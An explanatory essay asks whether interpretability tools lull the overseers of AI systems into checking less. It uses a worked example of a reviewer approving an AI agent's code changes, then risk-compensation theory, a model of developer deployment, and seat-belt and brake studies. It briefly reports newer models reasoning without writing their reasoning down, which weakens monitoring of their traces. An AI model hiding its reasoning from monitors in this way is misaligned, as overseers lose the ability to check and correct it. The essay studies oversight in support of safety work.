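# Do interpretability tools make the people who oversee AI less vigilant?

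## What would count as an interpretability tool relaxing an overseer's vigilance?

Interpretability tools are methods for showing why an AI system behaved as it did. Some mark the parts of an input that mattered most, some produce an explanation in prose, and some interpret the numbers a neural network computes internally. Developers and regulators hope these tools will help people catch an AI system's mistakes and misconduct. But someone who believes a good tool has already screened a system's work has less reason to check it themselves, so anything the tool missed may go unnoticed.

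### The overseer

An overseer is a person, a team or another AI system whose job is to check an AI system's outputs or conduct and to stop or correct it. For example, a reviewer at a software company might check code changes proposed by an AI agent. Each change comes with a report of the bug it should fix. The reviewer reads the change, runs whatever tests she thinks worthwhile, and either rejects it or approves it to go into the product. Her vigilance is the effort she puts into this, meaning the minutes she spends, the tests she runs and her willingness to reject a change. An observer can count all of these, so the same measures work if the company gives the reviewing to a second AI model.

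The European Union's AI Act defines the overseer's job in law for systems it classes as high-risk. Its human oversight provision, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires overseers to be able to monitor the system, interpret its output with the tools available, override it and halt it. They must also "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing.

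### The tools

Feature highlights are the oldest kind in common use. A program scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output and shades the parts that score highest. For the code reviewer, it might shade the three lines of the bug report that most influenced the change. She still has to decide whether it made sense to act on those lines. Example-based explanations are closely related but show similar past cases instead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares the two as separate styles.

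A written explanation is text the model generates to justify its output. For example, the explanation for a code change might be that it fixes a crash by adding a missing check for empty files. The model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation can be fluent and still misdescribe the change or the reasons for it.

Reasoning traces are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Unlike a written explanation, a trace is something the model can use to reach its answer, so an overseer has some hope of seeing the real reasons in it. Recent models have weakened that hope. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the traces of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring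 than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is one reason people are interested in tools that read activations, the long lists of numbers a network computes between input and output. Three such tools are relevant here.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each list of numbers as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model then labels each entry by reading the text that triggers it most strongly. The dictionary can have gaps, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that predicts well on one body of text may fail on another.

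An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer plain questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to play the game Taboo, which hints at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle can name the word when given that model's activations and asked what it is. Oracles are hard to evaluate because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. A correct answer therefore does not prove that it read anything from the activations that was not in the text.

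A natural-language autoencoder describes a model's activations in English without being asked a question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a passage of English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. Training rewards the pair for matching the original activation closely. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the autoencoders score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. This objective doesn't require the English to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text and by adding a penalty during later training. The passages still contain invented details. For example, a passage produced from a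 couplet about a hungry rabbit included the false claim that the text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket".

Inventions of that sort are easy to catch by checking the original text, but a false claim about the model's unspoken reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore describes reading the passages for themes and seeking independent corroboration before fully trusting a finding. The technique is improving. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims, although they also found that extended training can hurt performance on some auditing tasks. For now, using this tool carefully requires more checking by the overseer, which is the habit that interpretability tools might weaken.

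When a reviewer uses any of these tools, the tool's account of a code change may be wrong as well as the change itself, and either error can occur without the other. An accurate account is most useful to her when the change is bad, because it can expose the fault, whereas an inaccurate one can hide it.

### Reliance, and how accuracy can mislead

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output and is distinct from trust, which is an attitude. A reviewer may distrust an AI agent and still approve its changes because she has forty more to review before evening. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the factors besides trust that drive reliance. Questionnaires about trust therefore cannot establish whether a tool has made overseers less vigilant.

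Overreliance is accepting an incorrect output, and it is measured as the share of incorrect outputs that a person accepts. Underreliance is rejecting a correct output. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses wording from earlier work to define it as the "ability to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and to act on that distinction.

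As a made-up example, suppose that the agent proposes 100 changes, 80 right and 20 wrong. The reviewer checks them without an interpretability tool, then checks a comparable batch with one.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right changes | Appropriate reliance: 60 without the tool, 74 with it | Underreliance: 20 without the tool, 6 with it |
| 20 wrong changes | Overreliance: 8 without the tool, 12 with it | Appropriate rejection: 12 without the tool, 8 with it |

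Without the tool she makes 72 correct decisions (60 plus 12), and with it she makes 82 (74 plus 8). Her total accuracy rises by ten points, and a company that looked only at that figure would buy the tool. But her overreliance also rises, from 40% (8 in 20) to 60% (12 in 20), so 50% more faulty changes enter the product.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let *a* be the share of right outputs that she accepts and *b* the share of wrong ones. Then

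accuracy = 0.8 × *a* + 0.2 × (1 − *b*).

Because right outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one, a one-point rise in *a* offsets a rise of up to four points in *b*. A reviewer who becomes more willing to approve everything will therefore raise both shares and look more accurate, without having learned anything about which changes are faulty. The problem gets worse as the agent improves. With 99 right outputs to every wrong one, a one-point rise in *a* offsets a rise of up to 99 points in *b*, so total accuracy barely reflects whether she still catches errors.

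Whether the tool in the example has done net harm depends on how harmful each kind of error is. It saved 14 good changes from rejection and let through 4 more bad ones, so the company is worse off if accepting a bad change does more than 3.5 times as much harm as rejecting a good one (14 divided by 4). That is probably not true if the bad changes are typos in a menu, but it almost certainly is if they are security holes.

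Researchers do not always report the figures that would show whether a tool relaxes vigilance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that they had selected for measuring appropriate reliance in some form. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported overreliance. Newer work such as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results separately for correct and incorrect advice.

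The four cells don't show whether a reviewer who approved a wrong change was misled by the agent or the tool, or would have made the same mistake unaided. Most experimenters deal with this by asking participants for their own answer first, then showing them the AI's advice and counting those who gave up a right answer. That works for a quiz, but a code reviewer usually forms no view of her own before she sees the agent's work. In real oversight, it is more practical to compare similar batches reviewed with and without the tool.

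### Three routes to a worse outcome

Four more faulty changes got through in the example, and we can't tell why from the table. There are at least three possible reasons, and they need different remedies.

One is persuasion, in which the reviewer examines a faulty change as carefully as ever but comes to believe it is sound after reading the tool's account of it. Generated prose is well suited to this. According to *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, a fluent explanation can raise credibility even when the underlying reasoning is weak. If persuasion is at work, reviewers should spend as much time and run as many tests per change as before, but approve more faulty changes. The effect should also depend on what the account contains, and shrink when a vague explanation replaces a convincing one.

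Reduced checking, unlike persuasion, means that the reviewer runs fewer tests because the tool is there, whatever it shows about the change she is reviewing. The clearest evidence would be a drop in effort on changes for which the tool shows nothing. Suppose a company told its reviewers that an activation reader was screening all changes in the background, but showed them none of its results. If testing then dropped, persuasion could not be the explanation, because no one had given the reviewers an argument about any particular change.

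A fall in effort does not by itself prove harm, because a tool that points to the suspicious function is meant to let a reviewer skip the other forty. In research on operators of automated systems, the usual definition of complacency, as *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives it, requires both that monitoring fall below some normative rate and that failures follow. The size of the loss also matters. Suppose a tool would cut the number of faulty changes a reviewer approves from 8 to 4 if she kept up her old habits, but she relaxes and approves 7. She has lost three quarters of the expected benefit, a share known as the offset, but oversight is still slightly better than before. The tool would weaken oversight only if she approved more than 8, which would be an offset above 100%.

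Finally, a tool may change how the organisation behaves even if the reviewer works as before. Her managers, reassured by the tool, may let the agent change the payment system as well as the help pages, or assign one reviewer where there used to be three. *AI Safety* (2024) gives a similar example from climbing, in which chalk improves a climber's grip, so she gets higher before she slips, and the fall is worse. Reviewers' records would not reveal this change. The evidence would be in decisions about deployment, staffing and permissions, but it would also have to show that managers made them because of the tool, which is hard to establish if the company was already expanding its use of AI. A company may correctly judge that better instruments allow more ambitious use, so the extra risk is a problem only when it exceeds the risk the tool removes.

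Persuasion and reduced checking are hard to tell apart in practice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes users who believe plausible-sounding explanations without closely examining their accuracy or logic. The explanation's content may have persuaded them, or its mere presence may have made a close look feel unnecessary. A tool can also reduce checking by taking up time that the reviewer would have spent on tests.

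### Risk compensation and its neighbours

Risk compensation is behaving less carefully because a safety measure has lowered the perceived risk. The idea is usually traced to the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety standards, though *Give PrEP a chance* describes that study's results as since proven erroneous. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of pandemic behaviour, defines risk compensation more strictly, requiring that a behaviour that lowers the real probability of something bad cause another behaviour that raises it. Mask-wearing would meet this definition if it lowered the chance of infection but also led people to stand closer together, which raises that chance.

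Reduced checking fits that pattern if the reviewer relaxes because she feels protected. So does an organisation's decision to take more risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) briefly applies this idea to AI, comparing improvements in model performance to seatbelts that can lead operators into riskier behaviour. Persuasion does not fit, because a persuaded reviewer errs by acting on bad evidence from the tool, which she could do even if she were fully vigilant.

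Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of checking for oneself, is easy to confuse with risk compensation. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, covers errors of commission, where someone follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. Automation bias can occur without a safety measure or any change over time. The reviewer who approved 8 faulty changes before the tool arrived may already have been showing automation bias towards the agent. Risk compensation is a difference between what she does with the tool and what she would have done without it. The two can occur together, because an interpretability tool is itself an automated system. If the activation reader reports nothing unusual and she stops checking, she has deferred to it, possibly because it made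 her feel safe.

Moral hazard is a term from insurance for people taking more risk or using more services because someone else pays. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* uses it as another name for risk compensation, and *Long-Acting Lipid-Lowering Injectables and Behavioral Moral Hazard* treats the two as closely related. For oversight, they are worth distinguishing. Suppose the company announces it will no longer blame reviewers for faulty changes that the tool has cleared. A reviewer may then test less even if she thinks the tool is useless, because she no longer risks blame, though the risk to the product is unchanged. Making her responsible again would fix that, but it would have much less effect on a reviewer who believes the tool has made the code safe.

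## Why might a safety measure make people less careful?

When a tool makes code safer, a reviewer may reasonably test it less because she has better uses for the time. Researchers developed most of the theory behind this to explain why drivers might drive less carefully when they have seat belts or better brakes. Economists and psychologists gave different explanations, and they disagreed about how much of a safety measure's benefit would remain once people became less careful.

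### Trading safety for other things

Sam Peltzman (1975) models a driver as someone who wants both to stay safe and to get somewhere quickly. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, explains the model in terms of "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. More intensity brings a higher chance of death, and the driver picks the combination of the two he likes best. A seat belt makes each increase in speed less deadly, so the driver tends to go faster, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls.

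*Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010) separates two opposing effects of a safety measure. A safer car reduces the loss from a crash, but it also leads the driver to hurry, which makes a crash more likely. Whether the driver ends up safer depends on which effect is larger, and the theory doesn't predict which. Peltzman's data seemed to show that the two cancelled out. In an interview with Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls that work "primitive" and says his critics accept the theory and dispute only the size of the response.

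The same reasoning applies to the code reviewer. Suppose a batch contains 16 faulty changes and each hour of testing catches, on average, half of those that remain. She has other work waiting, so she stops when another hour would catch fewer than three. Without a tool, she tests for two hours, which reduces the faulty changes from 16 to 8 and then to 4. A third hour would catch only two more, so she approves the remaining 4.

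Now suppose the company buys a tool that removes some of the faults before she starts. The table shows the offset, or share of the expected benefit lost, for three such tools.

| Faults left for her to find | Hours she tests | Faults she approves | Faults she would approve if she still tested for two hours | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (no tool) | 2 | 4 | 4 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 | 136% |
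| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 43% |

The tool that leaves 8 faults saves her an hour but doesn't improve the product. The better tool, which leaves 5, makes the product worse than it would be with no tool, because even the first hour of testing no longer seems worthwhile. This happens only because she works in whole hours. If she could stop at any minute, her reduced testing would never offset more than 100% of the tool's benefit in this example. The best tool more than makes up for the testing she drops, so the product improves.

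The figures also depend on what testing is like. Suppose she has only one test, which takes an hour and catches nine faults in ten. She would run it whether she had no tool or either of the two weaker ones, so the offset for those tools would be zero. Peltzman's theory is therefore compatible with an offset of any size. Predicting the size for a real overseer requires knowing how much she values her time and how many faults each further check would catch.

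### Holding to a target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982). He argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target level of risk, which is the amount of risk people are willing to accept in return for the benefits of what they are doing. Homeostasis is the kind of self-regulation that keeps body temperature steady.

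The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat. A driver senses some level of danger and adjusts his driving to match the level he accepts. If new brakes make the road feel safer than he requires, he speeds up until it feels as risky as before. After a delay, the resulting accidents change drivers' sense of how dangerous the road is, and they adjust again. Opening a window cools a house only until the heating brings the temperature back, and a lasting change requires resetting the dial, which in this model means changing the level of danger drivers accept.

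On this theory, the offset is complete in the long run when risk is measured per hour of driving or per head of population, but not per mile. If a car halves the risk of each mile and its owner responds by driving twice as fast, his risk per hour is unchanged but each mile is safer. Likewise, a tool might halve the share of faulty changes that a reviewer approves while she gets through twice as many changes a day. The same number of faults would enter the product each day, though a company that wanted more software might still consider the tool a success.

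People may also compensate in a different activity. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a hypothetical cigarette that is half as deadly. Smokers respond by smoking twice as much, so each runs the same risk as before, but deaths from smoking rise because fewer people quit and more start. The theory predicts that people then cut back on other unhealthy habits, so total deaths from lifestyle stay about the same. A researcher who measured only deaths from smoking would find an offset above 100%, while one who measured deaths from all habits would find an offset of about 100%.

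This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. Vrolix reports the complaint that Wilde never explained how people set their target or how anyone could measure it. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, points out that if accidents fall after a safety measure, the theory implies that the target must somehow have changed. Wilde's target also depends on the costs and benefits of risky behaviour, which change when a device makes speed less dangerous. If the device can shift the target, the theory no longer predicts a full offset and becomes hard to tell apart from Peltzman's.

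Evidence of compensation is therefore not enough to establish homeostasis. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* tests the two separately, treating compensation as observable behaviour and homeostasis as one possible psychological mechanism behind it.

If Peltzman is right, a company can greatly reduce the number of faults with a good enough interpretability tool, even though the reviewer relaxes. If Wilde is right, no tool will bring a lasting improvement by itself, and the company has to change how much risk the reviewer accepts, for instance by rewarding her for the faults she catches.

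### When compensation is likely

James Hedlund gave a more practical account in a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000, proposing four conditions for judging when people will "use up" the safety they have gained. Vrolix and Masliah both report these conditions. People are unlikely to compensate if they do not notice the measure, if it does not affect them, if they have no motive to change their behaviour, or if someone tightly controls that behaviour.

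Drivers notice better brakes every time they stop, and a reviewer will notice an explanation printed beside each code change. A company could instead run an activation reader in the background without telling her. She would then have no reason to relax, but the tool wouldn't help her find faults. Her managers would still know about it, so they might become less careful themselves and give the AI agent wider permissions.

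A safety measure can make people less careful by making their task easier or by making it feel safer. Interpretability tools may do both, since a written explanation makes a change quicker to understand and a reading of the model's activations that shows no problems is reassuring. Some tools could instead make people more careful, for example if a reviewer finds obvious fabrications in the output of a natural-language autoencoder. But when most of an agent's changes are sound, an accurate tool will usually show no problems, and weeks of such results could make the reviewer less cautious.

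According to Vrolix, most arguments about risk compensation depend on motive. A driver saves time by speeding up, and a reviewer with forty more changes to check that day saves time by skipping a test. Paying the reviewer per change would strengthen the motive. An outside auditor whose fee depends on finding faults has the opposite incentive, and might use the time a tool saves to look further. For an AI overseer, the equivalent of motive is what its training rewarded and how much computing time its operators allow for each review.

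Control is the condition that a company can most easily change without making the tool less useful. The company can require the same tests on every change, whatever the tool reports, and check that the reviewer ran them. Attention is harder to enforce, because the reviewer can run every test and still skim the results. Vrolix notes that traffic law gives only nominal control over drivers, since the police do not enforce most of it rigorously. The EU AI Act requires overseers to remain aware of over-reliance, but this is also hard to enforce because awareness leaves no record for an inspector to examine.

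A reviewer with a visible tool, a heavy workload and freedom over how hard she looks therefore meets all four conditions. Hedlund's rules don't include an estimate of how much she will relax, but work by Rune Elvik, which Vrolix also describes, helps a little. Elvik expects people to compensate more when they were already holding back because of the danger that the measure removes. For example, drivers who slowed down for a narrow road will speed up when it is widened. If the reviewer tested heavily because she could not tell why the agent had made its changes, she loses that reason to test once a tool shows her why. If she was already skimming, she can't become much less vigilant.

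Elvik also expects people to respond more to measures that prevent accidents, such as better brakes, than to measures that reduce injuries, such as airbags. An interpretability tool is closer to better brakes, since it is meant to stop a fault before release. A system that automatically reverses a bad change after release is closer to an airbag. By Elvik's reasoning, reviewers would relax more with an interpretability tool than with automatic reversal.

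### Who bears the loss

The comparison with driving has an important limit, because drivers bear more of the risk of their own carelessness than reviewers do. A driver who trusts his brakes too much may be killed in a crash, but if a reviewer trusts her tool too much, the company's customers may lose their data while she suffers little more than embarrassment.

Peltzman's theory allows for harm to others. His driver weighs the risk of his own death, and a safety device that protects him may lead him to drive in a way that endangers pedestrians. Nearly everyone an overseer's mistakes can hurt is in the pedestrian's position. In the example above, the reviewer stopped testing when an hour would catch fewer than three faults. She set that threshold by how much she values her hour and how much a missed fault would hurt her personally. Customers would probably want her to continue for much longer.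 So her level of care may be too low for them even before she gets the tool, and the tool could lower it further. A driver who gives up some of his own safety gets speed in return, but when the reviewer relaxes, she saves the time and other people bear the risk.

Drivers also get feedback that overseers often lack. A driver who narrowly avoids a crash learns at once that he has become careless. A faulty code change may do damage months later, in a part of the product that the reviewer never sees, and perhaps nobody will trace it back to her. This matters for Wilde's theory because his thermostat works only if people eventually learn the true level of danger. The ILO Encyclopaedia accepts that actual risk can keep differing from the target if people consistently misjudge it. An overseer who never hears about her mistakes could misjudge the risk indefinitely and accept more of it than she intends.

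Some overseers are careful out of professional pride or because the rules require it. Their care depends little on the chance of an accident, so a tool that lowers that chance gives them less reason to become careless.

### A developer choosing how far to go

The arguments so far concern how carefully one person checks. The economist Philip Trammell has modelled how an AI developer chooses how capable a system to deploy after safety work has made such systems less dangerous. His example is training models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models more reliable but may also make developers comfortable releasing more powerful ones.

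In the model, people outside the developer do an amount *S* of safety work. The developer sees it and then chooses *C*, how capable the system is or how widely it is deployed. The system either causes a catastrophe, which the developer values at zero, or is safe, which the developer values at *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of doing without the system. *k* is positive if the developer would rather have no new AI than a catastrophe, which Trammell considers the more typical case.

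The probability of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*). It equals 1 when *C* is zero, falls as *C* rises, and falls more slowly when there has been more safety work. The developer therefore chooses *C* to maximise

expected utility = (*C* + *k*) × exp(−*C*/*S*).

As *C* increases, the prize grows at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer raises *C* until the two rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is smaller than *k*, it deploys nothing. Otherwise, the probability of survival at the chosen level of capability is exp(−1 + *k*/*S*).

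Suppose that *k* is 1. When *S* is also 1, the developer deploys nothing and survival is certain. When *S* rises to 2, the developer chooses *C* = 1 and the probability of survival falls to 0.61. When *S* rises to 4, the developer chooses *C* = 3 and the probability falls to 0.47. More safety work has made catastrophe more likely. The developer's expected utility still rises, from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89, but anyone who shares the danger without sharing the benefits is worse off.

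The size of the offset depends on *k*. The table shows what happens when safety work doubles from 2 to 4.

| Value of *k* | Survival at *S* = 2 | Survival at *S* = 4 | Survival at *S* = 4 if *C* had not changed | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (no AI is worse than catastrophe) | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 75% |
| 0 (no AI is as bad as catastrophe) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 100% |
| 1 (no AI is better than catastrophe) | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 178% |

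When *k* is zero, the developer doubles *C* whenever *S* doubles, so the danger stays the same. This is the full offset that Wilde predicted, although nobody in the model has a target level of risk. When *k* is 1, the developer starts out more cautious because it has something to lose. When *S* doubles, it then triples *C*, from 1 to 3, and survival falls.

These results also depend on how *S* enters the formula. Because only the ratio of *C* to *S* matters, doubling the safety work allows twice the capability at the same risk. Safety work therefore lets a developer increase capability with less risk, much as a seat belt lets a driver go faster with less risk in Peltzman's theory. Work that made modest systems safer without doing the same for powerful ones would give the developer less reason to increase capability, and Trammell recommends favouring such work, other things being equal.

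The effect of safety work also depends on whether the developer can still adjust *C* in response. If *C* is already fixed at 1, raising *S* from 2 to 4 raises survival from 0.61 to 0.78. In practice developers take time to respond, so safety work may bring a temporary gain. Trammell also assumes that the developer does no safety work of its own. If it did, outside work might lead it to do less, which he calls crowding out and treats separately from risk compensation. A reviewer who runs fewer tests because she has a tool resembles crowding out, while managers who give the agent wider permissions are making the choice he models.

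#### A limit on what there is to gain

The model so far lets the developer gain without limit by raising *C*, which Trammell regards as unrealistic. If the developer instead gains nothing from raising *C* beyond 3, it reaches that cap when *S* is 4 and survival is 0.47. After that, it no longer offsets additional safety work by raising *C*. Survival returns to 0.61 when *S* is 6 and reaches 0.78 when *S* is 12. Without the cap, the developer would choose *C* = 11 when *S* is 12, and survival would be only 0.40.

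Safety work then increases harm at first and reduces it later. Trammell illustrates this with aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. But once flying was safe enough to be common, passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying, so further improvements made each flight much safer.

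This kind of compensation happens only if fear of catastrophe is holding the developer back. If a developer is already going as far as it can, making its systems safer will not lead it to go further. When Trammell wrote, he thought safety concerns were restraining developers only slightly, so the effect would be small. He expected the effect to grow if developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

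#### A mistaken belief about safety

The developer may also be wrong about how much the safety work has achieved. Suppose that *k* is 1 and *S* is 2, but the developer believes that *S* is 4. It chooses *C* = 3, and survival is 0.22 instead of the 0.61 it would be if the developer knew the true value. A developer with the opposite bias would be safer than it realised. If *S* were 4 and it believed the figure was 2, it would choose *C* = 1 and survival would be 0.78. In this model, the developer compensates even when its belief is correct, but overestimating *S* can make the consequences much worse, and underestimating it can largely prevent them.

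Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz reach a related result for individuals. In their model, people choose sensibly given their beliefs, but they underestimate risk, most of all when it is moderate. Making the environment safer can lead them to switch from a low risk that they judge well to a moderate one that they judge badly. They may then be worse off by their own standards, and a regulator could sometimes help them by making the environment less safe.

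An interpretability tool could create such a mistake if it raised confidence more than it raised safety. Suppose a new tool increases *S* only from 2 to 2.2, but leads the developer to believe that *S* is 4. Survival falls from 0.61 to 0.26. If the developer had judged the tool correctly, it would have chosen *C* = 1.2, and survival would have been 0.58. In this case, the tool's makers could undo most of the damage without improving the tool, by convincing the developer that it misses as much as it does.

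## How good is the evidence that people compensate for safety measures?

Peltzman's theory doesn't predict how much of a safety measure's benefit people give up, so this has to be measured. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) collects 24 comparisons between a change's actual effect on road safety and the effect engineers would expect if road users behaved as before. Some measures worked better than expected, others lost part of their benefit, and a few did harm. Most of the dispute since Peltzman's study has been about how common each result is.

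### Peltzman's complete offset

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit safety features including seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman used earlier trends in road deaths, along with economic and other variables, to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. He concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, because extra deaths among people outside cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them. In a shorter account, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he claimed only that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

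Peltzman's result depends heavily on his estimate of what would have happened without the rules. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that his equations were unstable when rebuilt, and therefore useless for prediction. His comparisons over time also disagreed with his comparisons between places. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had used poor proxies and lumped together different kinds of death. For example, a boom in motorcycling can raise deaths outside cars even if car drivers are as careful as ever. When Robertson accounted for motorcycles and removed the proxies, the same model indicated that regulation had saved lives.

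Other economists then repeated the analysis with more data. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but much less than the benefit of the devices. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) found little or none. These results are hard to reconcile with a complete offset, but they are consistent with a partial one.

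### Seat belts

Seat-belt laws allow a better test, because they make many people start wearing a belt on a known date. *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking* (Lund and Zador, 1984) compared changes in driving in Newfoundland, which passed such a law, and Nova Scotia, which had none. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% in Newfoundland and did not change in Nova Scotia. The researchers measured speed, following distance, stopping at amber lights and the gaps drivers accepted when turning across traffic. These changed by similar amounts in both provinces, except that Newfoundland drivers became slower on four-lane expressways, which is the opposite of compensation.

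This is good evidence about the typical driver, but weaker evidence about reckless drivers, who tend to be the last to obey a belt law and may have been among the 23% still not wearing a belt. Experiments have also given conflicting results. In a test-track study Evans describes, putting a belt on or taking it off made no consistent difference to speed, but in a 1994 experiment, people drove faster and less carefully when belted.

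*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003), the largest study here, used records of belt use and road deaths from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if belts made drivers careless, more of these people should have died as belt use rose.

The answer depends on the method. The table shows the change in deaths per mile driven associated with a 10% rise in seat belt use, such as from 50% to 55% of people.

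| Method | Deaths in cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Compare states, allowing for income, traffic and other differences | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Compare each state with itself over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| As above, but count only changes in belt use that came from new laws | −1.3% | −0.4% |

The top row seems to support Peltzman, but it also implies that belts kill the people wearing them. Cohen and Einav attribute this result to people being more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. Comparing each state with itself over time removes the lasting differences between states, but people may still buckle up more in years when their state's roads get worse. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that followed new laws. They argue that the timing of these laws depended mostly on legislators' agendas and had little to do with recent deaths. Several earlier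 studies that found compensation, including some by Garbacz, had not accounted for the effect of danger on belt use.

With the best of the three methods, the estimated change in deaths outside cars was too small to distinguish from zero. The margin of error ran from about 2.8% fewer deaths to 2.0% more. The United States had about 35,000 deaths a year in cars and 5,000 outside them, so a 10% rise in belt use would have saved roughly 470 people in cars and, at the worst end of that range, killed about 100 people outside them. The study is therefore strong evidence that extra deaths outside cars did not offset all the lives saved in them, but it could easily have missed an offset of a fifth.

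Cohen and Einav also found, in one version of their analysis, that deaths outside cars rose by almost 9% in states whose laws let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. The increase disappeared when they analysed the number of deaths per mile instead of its logarithm. They could not explain the increase, but they doubt that it reflects compensation, because belt use itself showed no such effect.

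### Better brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer. The brakes did well on test tracks, and Evans cites a forecast that fitting them to every car in Germany would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports a test on real roads. Aschenbrenner and Biehl assigned Munich taxi drivers at random to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes, so more careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected crash records from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

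Evans reports that drivers with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others, but the same number overall. The additional crashes were less severe than the ones avoided, so he thinks the brakes still reduced harm, though by less than expected. Compensation can therefore fully offset the expected reduction in crashes while only partly offsetting the reduction in injuries. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six forms of compensation, including inattentive driving by people who felt safer, which is very close to the worry that overseers will become less vigilant.

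Compensation may not account for all the missing benefit. In the United States, cars with anti-lock brakes had fewer collisions with other vehicles but seemed to run off the road more often, and the road safety regulator NHTSA set up a research programme to find out why. One possibility is that anti-lock brakes let drivers steer while braking hard, so a driver who swerves can now steer off the road. The British transport research organisation TRL found that drivers reported fewer accidents the more they knew about anti-lock brakes. However, even the women who knew most reported about as many accidents as drivers without the system. Some people may have been unable to use the brakes well, however careful they were.

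Evans and a colleague measured compensation more directly on a private road. They asked drivers to cross in front of an oncoming car and changed how fast the drivers' own car could accelerate. Better acceleration gave the drivers an extra half-second of safety margin, but they gave up 74% of it by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They were still slightly safer than before. Similarly, Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than drivers on ordinary tyres but kept a larger margin against skidding.

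### The dispute over risk homeostasis

Aschenbrenner and Biehl designed the taxi trial to test Wilde's theory, which predicts that technical measures bring no lasting benefit unless they change how much risk people accept. The unchanged crash total is some of the best evidence for the theory. Its supporters also point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Motor insurance claims fell by 40%, then returned to normal over about six weeks. Deaths also fell, and took about two years to return to their earlier level. This pattern fits Wilde's theory if drivers overestimated the danger at first and relaxed as they learned the true level. It also fits the simpler idea that people take care with anything unfamiliar.

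The seat-belt results and long-term trends are much harder for the theory to explain. US road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012 and did not return to their old level. Evans adds that deaths per mile were more than 800% higher on some rural roads than on urban motorways, and that a gap remains when he converts the figures to risk per hour. Drivers could hardly equalise these risks even if they tried, just as pilots cannot make landing as safe as cruising.

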